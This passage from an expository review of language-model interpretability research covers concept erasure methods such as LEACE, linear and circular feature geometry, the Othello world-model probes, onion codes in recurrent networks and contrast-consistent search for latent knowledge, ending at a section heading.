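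It is less clear that gender itself remained. The words at the female end included "sew" and "diets", and those at the male end included "teammates" and "knee surgery", so the clusters may partly reflect topics such as housework and sport. This hardly matters for fairness, since a program that screens job applications could discriminate by topic just as well. It matters for interpretability because, if a concept has many correlates, a classifier can recover its label from them even when the concept's own direction is gone.

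### Erasing whatever a linear probe can find

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let probes choose the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until a new one does no better than always guessing the most common label.

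Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict gender from GloVe vectors, each time removing the direction it used. After 35 rounds, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But a small neural network could still predict gender from the final vectors with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's bias and that of its neighbours only fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

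The number of rounds needed to remove a concept does not reliably show how many dimensions it occupies. In the earlier example, the activation is *h* = *t*(1, 0) + *f*(0.6, 0.8), where *t* is now 1 for female and −1 for male, and *f* is an independent property with the value 2 or −2. A classifier with weights along (0.8, −0.6) separates the genders perfectly. Removing that direction leaves 0.6*t* + *f* along (0.6, 0.8), which still predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.75. A second round removes this last dimension, and therefore all information about *f* as well. Gender changes the activation only along (1, 0), but the method needed two rounds because it first removed (0.8, −0.6), the direction that is best for reading gender.

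Removing the mean difference, here (1, 0), would have been enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors. A single projection that removed the difference between the group averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. Its main theorem is that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. This applies to any loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

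The first half of the proof assumes that all classes have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output on the class's average activation, so its average output is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average output, by Jensen's inequality. Always guessing that output therefore does at least as well as the probe. The second half assumes that the averages differ. Starting from the best constant guess, a small step of the weights along the difference between the class averages then lowers the loss of logistic regression, so a probe can do better than any constant guess.

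Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, which researchers call whitening. It then projects out the direction that separates the averages, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this amounts to

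*h* → *h* − *s*(*h*)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where *s*(*h*) is the discriminant reading, centred on zero and scaled so that its average differs by 1 between the classes. LEACE therefore uses the discriminant direction to measure how much to remove and the mean difference to remove it. In the example it turns (2.2, 1.6) into (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly the contribution of *f*. Projecting out (1, 0) in the ordinary way gives (0, 1.6), so it also removes part of what *f* contributed. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary removal of a steering vector is the special case of LEACE for activations that are already centred and whitened, and a model's activations normally are not.

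Even a perfect result can leave nonlinear information behind. If words with some property have readings of 1 or −1 and all other words have a reading of 0, both groups can average 0 while the size of the reading still shows exactly which words have the property. A linear probe trained afterwards would not find the property, but a later layer of the model could, because perceptrons compute nonlinear functions.

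The guarantee is also narrower for linear probes than it sounds. Suppose that *f* and *t* have the same sign in 90% of the examples. LEACE then leaves (*f* − 1.6*t*)(0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, female words read 0.4 in 90% of cases and −3.6 in the rest, while male words read −0.4 and 3.6. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender. Yet classifying words with a positive reading as female and the rest as male is right 90% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. The correlation also means that LEACE damages *f* by removing the part of it that varied with gender.

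In an experiment with biographies, *LEACE* removed gender from the activations of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, and used the altered activations to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the altered activations brought the gap back up to 0.158. One likely reason is that a concept can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within one part of it, such as among nurses, a weakness that Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out.

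### Whether the removal changes behaviour

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time, since it could see the word in this version of the test. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

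| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
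| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are a small sample, and the result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal, which lowered it to 57.3%.

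The top row of the table is hard to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for coarse parts of speech but only brought it back to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had evidently taken other information too.

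*LEACE* repeated the experiment for parts of speech with a more precise tool. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions from BERT, yet a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17, the maximum needed to make 18 class averages equal. The two methods also gave different results for where the model relies on parts of speech. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

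In a larger model, LLaMA-7B, *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information at every layer, and the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions did not change the error. An older erasure method, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. The model does seem to depend on the information, but using only the older method would have overestimated the effect by a factor of about 2.5.

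### One account of reading and steering

A transformer's activation for a word changes with the context, so it is less obvious what a gender direction would be. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built their answer on the model's last step. There the model compares the final activation λ(*x*) of a text *x* with a learned output vector γ(*y*) for each token *y*:

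*P*(*y* given *x*) is proportional to e^(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*))

They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are possible next words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". A linear representation of gender could then mean any of three things:

- Subspace: the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe on λ(*x*) can read whether the next word will be male or female.
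- Intervention: adding a certain vector to λ(*x*) makes female words more likely and leaves alone concepts that can vary freely from gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

The logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king" is λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the output vectors already serves as the weights of a probe. This links the subspace and measurement ideas.

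Intervention needs more care because adding a vector to change gender can also affect language. Suppose the output difference is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of a female word by 1 and those of a French word by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) still raises the log odds of a female word by 1 but leaves those of a French word unchanged.

To find such vectors in general, Park and colleagues measure angles with their causal inner product. Their concrete version uses Cov(γ), the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary:

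⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*

If γ_W is the output difference for gender, the steering vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Adding it changes the log odds for another concept, with output difference γ_Z, by the causal inner product ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩. This change is zero if the two concepts can vary freely of each other, because their output differences are then at right angles under that inner product. The same word pairs therefore give both a probe and a steering vector, and the inner product converts one into the other. In the example, the formula gives (1, −0.75) if the vocabulary varies equally and independently along the two differences.

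*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a change of coordinates at the last layer can also leave every prediction the same, so some choice of this kind is unavoidable.

In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues found consistent directions for gender, English-to-French translation, and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a whole and its parts. Nguyen and Leng object that many concepts have no suitable word pairs. For example, no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, since the words also differ in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards.

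### What the right angles prove

As Lee and colleagues stress, the theory covers only the final layer, because it depends on the formula that connects λ(*x*) directly to the output vectors. Further attention blocks and perceptrons lie between a middle layer and the output, so a difference between output vectors is not automatically a probe there, and a shift that leaves other concepts unchanged at the final layer may change them when applied earlier. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why probes and steering vectors work in middle layers.

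In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues question the evidence from angles between directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so they are within about one degree of a right angle. The researchers also applied the whitening step to random, untrained output vectors and found the same geometry as in a trained model.

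This objection weakens the claim that the covariance of the vocabulary identifies the inner product that makes the right pairs of concepts perpendicular, because nearly any inner product would seem to pass the test. The algebra that links probes to steering vectors is unaffected, since it holds for any inner product with that property. Showing that a steering vector changes gender but not language is better evidence, since a random vector would probably not change gender.

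Categories provide a harder test. Park and others later predicted that the vector for a category such as "mammal" is the vector for its parent, "animal", plus a part at right angles to it. The cosine between the parent and the added part should then be 0, whereas for unrelated vectors of equal length it is about −0.71. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this on mathematical structures in two reasoning models and measured −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, so true parents barely differed from random ones in the models' activations.

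The prediction held up much better in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which used Gemma-2B's output vectors for everyday words. The angles were close to 90 degrees for true parents but not for shuffled ones. However, the same pattern appeared in vectors derived only from how often words occur together, so it may not reflect anything special about how the model handles categories.

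### Which relations become linear

Counts of words that occur together may also help explain why the old analogies worked for some relations and failed for others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each they looked for a matrix *W* and a vector *b* such that

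*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

where *s* is the activation for the subject at a middle layer and *o* is the final activation from which the model predicts the object. The step from "king" to "queen" is the simplest case, in which *W* changes nothing and *b* is the gender direction. A relation can be linear in this wider sense without having any single direction.

They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples per relation and tested them by editing the model's activations. For instance, they changed the activation for "Miles Davis" to make the model answer that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They scored each relation by the share of edits that succeeded. They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data, which for the OLMo models meant searching about two trillion tokens.

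The score correlated at 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. A relation that was common enough could already be linear at the earliest snapshot, after 41 billion tokens.

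Merullo and colleagues caution that some rarer relations were also linear, and three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on size. Their counts also come from existing training data, where common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as simplicity. Training otherwise identical models on data in which one relation is made rarer would separate the effect of frequency from these other differences.

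## Days of the week, numbers and board positions: how many dimensions a concept needs

Unlike the step from "king" to "queen", the step from one day of the week to the next can't be a fixed vector. Adding the same vector seven times moves an activation further from where it started each time, but seven days after Monday it is Monday again.

### Why a week does not fit on a line

A model can't place all neighbouring days equally far apart, including Sunday and Monday, if it gives each day only one number. Going once through the week would take seven equal steps, each up or down, and would have to end at the starting number. Seven is odd, so the steps up and down can't cancel. Numbering the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday keeps them in order, but puts Sunday six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is.

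A circle solves the problem with two numbers per day. Counting from Monday as 0, day *k* has the position

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

| Day | Position on the circle | Reading of an early-versus-late probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0.43 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.97 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.78 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.78 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.97 |
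| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.43 |

Neighbouring days are now all 0.87 apart, and "one day later" is a rotation by about 51 degrees. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so this relation is linear in the wider sense that Merullo and colleagues used for countries and capitals, though adding a single vector cannot produce it.

The last column shows the readings an ordinary single-direction probe would give. Its direction is the mean of Monday to Wednesday minus the mean of Friday to Sunday, scaled to length 1. The probe separates the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1), but its readings don't follow the order of the week, because Tuesday's is higher than Monday's and Saturday's is lower than Sunday's. A perfect score on a two-way split is therefore not evidence that one dimension is enough for the concept.

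### Finding the circles in language models

A two-dimensional pattern in a model's activations may be nothing more than two unrelated features plotted together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore defined when a feature really needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet one of two conditions:

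- The parts are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture. On some inputs only *a* varies and *b* stays at zero, and these inputs form a separate group from the rest. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has a direction of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The second is the largest share of activations that fit into a narrow band around some line. In the idealised week above, one coordinate gives a lot of information about the other however we rotate the circle, and a narrow band can hold only two of the seven days.

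To search for such features, Engels and colleagues used the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. An autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions spread around a circle rather than two that span it, because both would have to be active for nearly every day of the week, and training penalises that. They therefore grouped the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. They found few other interpretable features, and did not know whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

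They then gave the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but answers at about chance level, so it evidently can't use them for this task. Engels and colleagues tested whether the other two models use the circles by intervening on their activations. They fitted a linear probe with two outputs to read a day's position on the circle from the activation at the day's token. They then replaced that position with the ideal position for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

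The autoencoder's circle worked nearly as well as the fitted probe, although it was not fitted to the calendar task. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the model's raw score for the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. At layer 6, without refitting, the circle still gave a lead of 2.32 points, while the probe had almost no effect.

### Numbers, and how a model adds months

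Numbers have an order and never wrap around, so a line might seem enough for them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line combined with several circles. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one circle, this shape is a helix, like a spring, and the version with four circles is also called a helix. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 27 and 37, have the same position on the circle with period 10. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

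To test the helix, they replaced GPT-J's activation for *a* with the fitted version while GPT-J solved problems of the form *a* + *b*. Restoring the true activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 points, and using the helix raised it by 7.21. The increase was 6.83 for the circles without the line, 6.13 for the first nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial in *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so number representations probably have more structure than the helix's nine quantities capture.

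One component tracks size, so GPT-J could in principle add along that line. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that adding with circles is more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. To find the last digit of 27 + 15, a model can add the two numbers' angles on the period-10 circle. 27 is at seven tenths of a turn and 15 is at five tenths, so the sum is one full turn and two tenths, which gives a last digit of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operations that combine the two angles.

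These number circles also change the explanation of the calendar problems. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solves them by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circle of months. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

They showed this by finding a small subspace at layer 18 that holds the sum and swapping its contents between prompts. Contents from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, the swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. In the reverse swap, contents from "six months after August" made the model complete an addition problem with 14 or 114. These reverse swaps gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. A circle for the answer appeared at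 the last token only around layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

The two findings are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model took from the question. This shows that the circle represents the day, but not that the model calculates by rotation. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward counting in one model, so other models may work differently. Even in their account, a single direction isn't enough, because the model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

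### What lies between two days

A circle through the seven days also contains the points between them, which may represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activation for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) added further support by showing that a model's output probabilities changed smoothly when the experimenters moved activations along a smooth curve through the seven days at a late layer.

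Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations along the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2. This time the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model were switching among seven states. They attribute the difference to the layers that follow, since a change near the output affects the answer almost directly, whereas an early change passes through many layers that can suppress or amplify it.

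They also confirmed the shifts for early and late times, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so time of day apparently has its own direction. The evidence that the model represents weekdays as seven separate states is good, but weekdays are separate things to begin with, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

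There is some evidence that models represent colour and temperature as continuous quantities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations between typical values of such quantities changes a model's descriptions smoothly and predictably.

Researchers have also found curved representations in larger models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the character count along a curve. Attention heads twist such curves to estimate how much room is left, and the model arranges the estimates so that a linear boundary separates "break" from "continue".

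Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in open models with around 100 billion parameters. Most of the models had a spherical map, which takes three dimensions. At best, the map explained 65% to 85% of the variance in the positions of held-out objects, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

### Linear but not one-dimensional

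Lee and colleagues count circles and helices as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but whether these shapes are counterexamples depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and added "One-Dimensionally" after other researchers objected. They now say that their circles are linear in that they lie within a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues agree that linearity does not require a single dimension, because an invertible linear change of coordinates turns planes into planes just as it turns lines into lines.

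The weekday experiments fit both of Olah's criteria for linearity, that features add up and that strength corresponds to length. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together and kept their arrangement, as expected if the context adds a vector. Consistent with the second criterion, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle when a prompt made the day less certain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the prompt indicated a single day.

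Linear probes can also read circular features. In the idealised week, a threshold of 0.8 on the first coordinate picks out Monday, and another direction picks out the weekend. A single direction in this plane can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because a straight cut can only split off consecutive days. A probe with two outputs recovers the whole circle. For gently curved features, even one dimension may capture most of the variation. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that one principal component captured over 90% of the variance for bracket nesting depth, and that linear probes were highly accurate.

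The missing dimension matters more when the goal is to remove a concept. Ablating the first coordinate of the idealised week leaves the second, which still has a different value for every day. The concept would therefore survive, and a researcher who checked only the ablated direction would not notice.

### The Othello board: a badly chosen concept

A circular representation needs more than one dimension but is still linear. A small model trained on the board game Othello seemed to offer a stronger counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3". The model learned to continue games with legal moves, with an error rate of only 0.01%, although its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

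Li and colleagues used probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda pointed out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model plays both colours, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is more useful to it than whether the disc is black. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained new linear probes on the same model with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty".

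| Probe | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), obtained nearly the same figures with the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

Algebra shows why linear probes failed on the original black and white labels. Let *m* be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let *p* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *p* = 1. If the model stores *m* and *p* along separate directions, black discs have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When these four pairs are equally common, the average for each colour is (0, 0). The theorem behind LEACE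 then implies that a linear probe can't do better than a constant guess, but a nonlinear probe can recover the colour by computing the product.

The linear probes still reached 75%, probably because they could tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of those and picked the colour of the rest at random would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%.

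If researchers can blame every failed probe on the choice of concept, no result could count against linearity. Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as a natural feature may depend on who is judging. For example, if a model that computes gravity stores the square of a distance, one could call that a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square.

Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" also gave directions that could be used to change the Othello model's predictions, which the probes' accuracy did not guarantee. Nanda and colleagues added one of these directions to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. It was 0.12 with the more complicated method of Li and colleagues, which adjusted activations step by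 step using the nonlinear probe.

### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, also tried changing the concept, but this did not help in their smallest networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation at each step. The researchers trained these networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of all sizes learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences correctly.

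The researchers first guessed that the final activation had a separate subspace for the symbol at each position. They then guessed that the subspaces held pairs of neighbouring symbols. They tested both guesses by swapping the contents of the supposed subspaces between sequences and checking whether the network's output changed as predicted.

| Entries in the activation | One symbol per subspace | Pairs of symbols | Onion code |
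|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Pairs explained the networks with 256 entries and about half the behaviour of those with 128. For the two smallest sizes, neither linear account worked. These networks give each symbol the same direction wherever it occurs and mark its position by length. In simplified form, a sequence of three symbols becomes

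*h* = *E*(first) + 0.1 × *E*(second) + 0.01 × *E*(third)

where *E* gives each symbol's direction. The digits of 3.72 work in a similar way. They all lie on one number line, and to find the 7 we first have to take away the 3. The network outputs the largest symbol, receives it back as input, subtracts its contribution and continues with the next, like someone peeling an onion. Neither a linear probe nor a simple nonlinear one could read the sequence all at once. The code directly contradicts the claim that length stands for strength, since a longer vector here means an earlier position.

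Csordás and colleagues think the small networks use the onion code because they lack space. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, which a network with 64 entries can hardly keep apart, whereas the onion code needs only 30. Their intervention for the onion code also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses the code. The evidence that the small networks use it is the intervention's success together with the failure of both linear accounts.

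The result refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The networks were tiny and were not transformers, and the code suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues reply that large models also have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions, so they may face the same pressure, but the paper did not test any large models.

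## Searching for knowledge without labels

Researchers can train a probe to read an Othello board because they know where every disc is. When nobody knows the answer to a question, there are no labels to train on. Even when people think they know the answer, a probe trained on their labels may learn what they believe rather than what the model has worked out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both "yes" and "no". They expected few other features in a model to be consistent in this way, and most of the later dispute is about that expectation.

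### From a question to a loss

The method has five steps:

1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but nobody records which.
2. Run the model on both texts and keep the activation at the last token of each.
3. Normalise the two sets separately. This means subtracting the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation.
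4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a number *p* between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that minimise the average over all questions of [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².
5. Average *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Without step 3, a probe could output 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No". It would have a perfect loss but give no information about which answer is true. A linear probe cannot do this when the two groups of texts have equal averages, by the theorem behind LEACE.

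The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow a probe that always outputs 0.5. The confidence term penalises that probe, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy the confidence term perfectly, but the consistency term rules it out. For the question about cats, some possible outputs have these losses:

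| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

With the outputs in the top row, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "yes".

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test labels, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. Logic could also identify the true end. Joining a true and a false statement with "and" gives a false statement, so the joined statements should land at the false end. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised.

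The method also depends on the balance of the labels. Suppose that true texts have a reading of 1, false ones have a reading of −1, and the right answer is "yes" to 90% of the questions. The "yes" texts then have an average reading of 0.8. Normalisation subtracts this average, which leaves a true "yes" text with a reading of only 0.2. If every answer were "yes", normalisation would remove the difference between true and false texts. Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail on unbalanced ones.

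### The first results, and what produced them

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared CCS with the models' own outputs, adjusted so that each of the two answers came up half the time, and with logistic regression trained on the correct labels. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data covered nine of the ten datasets.

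| Model | Model's outputs | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain was four points, and more than half of it came from T5. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, and a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others.

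In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe can be right when the output is wrong. But the prefix hardly affected most of the other models, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt, rather than the wrong answers in it, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

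It is doubtful that the logic in the loss explains these results. Burns and colleagues also tried the first principal component of the differences within each pair, which averaged 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeat an identity pointed out by Belrose and colleagues that helps to explain why the two methods are so close. For readings along any direction,

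Var(yes − no) = Var(yes) + Var(no) − 2 Cov(yes, no)

The first two terms on the right are large when readings lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two readings for a question have opposite signs, which resembles consistency.

Schouten and Bloem also trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms. On five datasets where the full method worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for the consistency term alone. Using other means to stop the probe from always outputting 0.5 did not make up for the missing confidence term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. Much of the success of CCS therefore seems to come from truth being prominent in these datasets.

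### Any yes-or-no property fits

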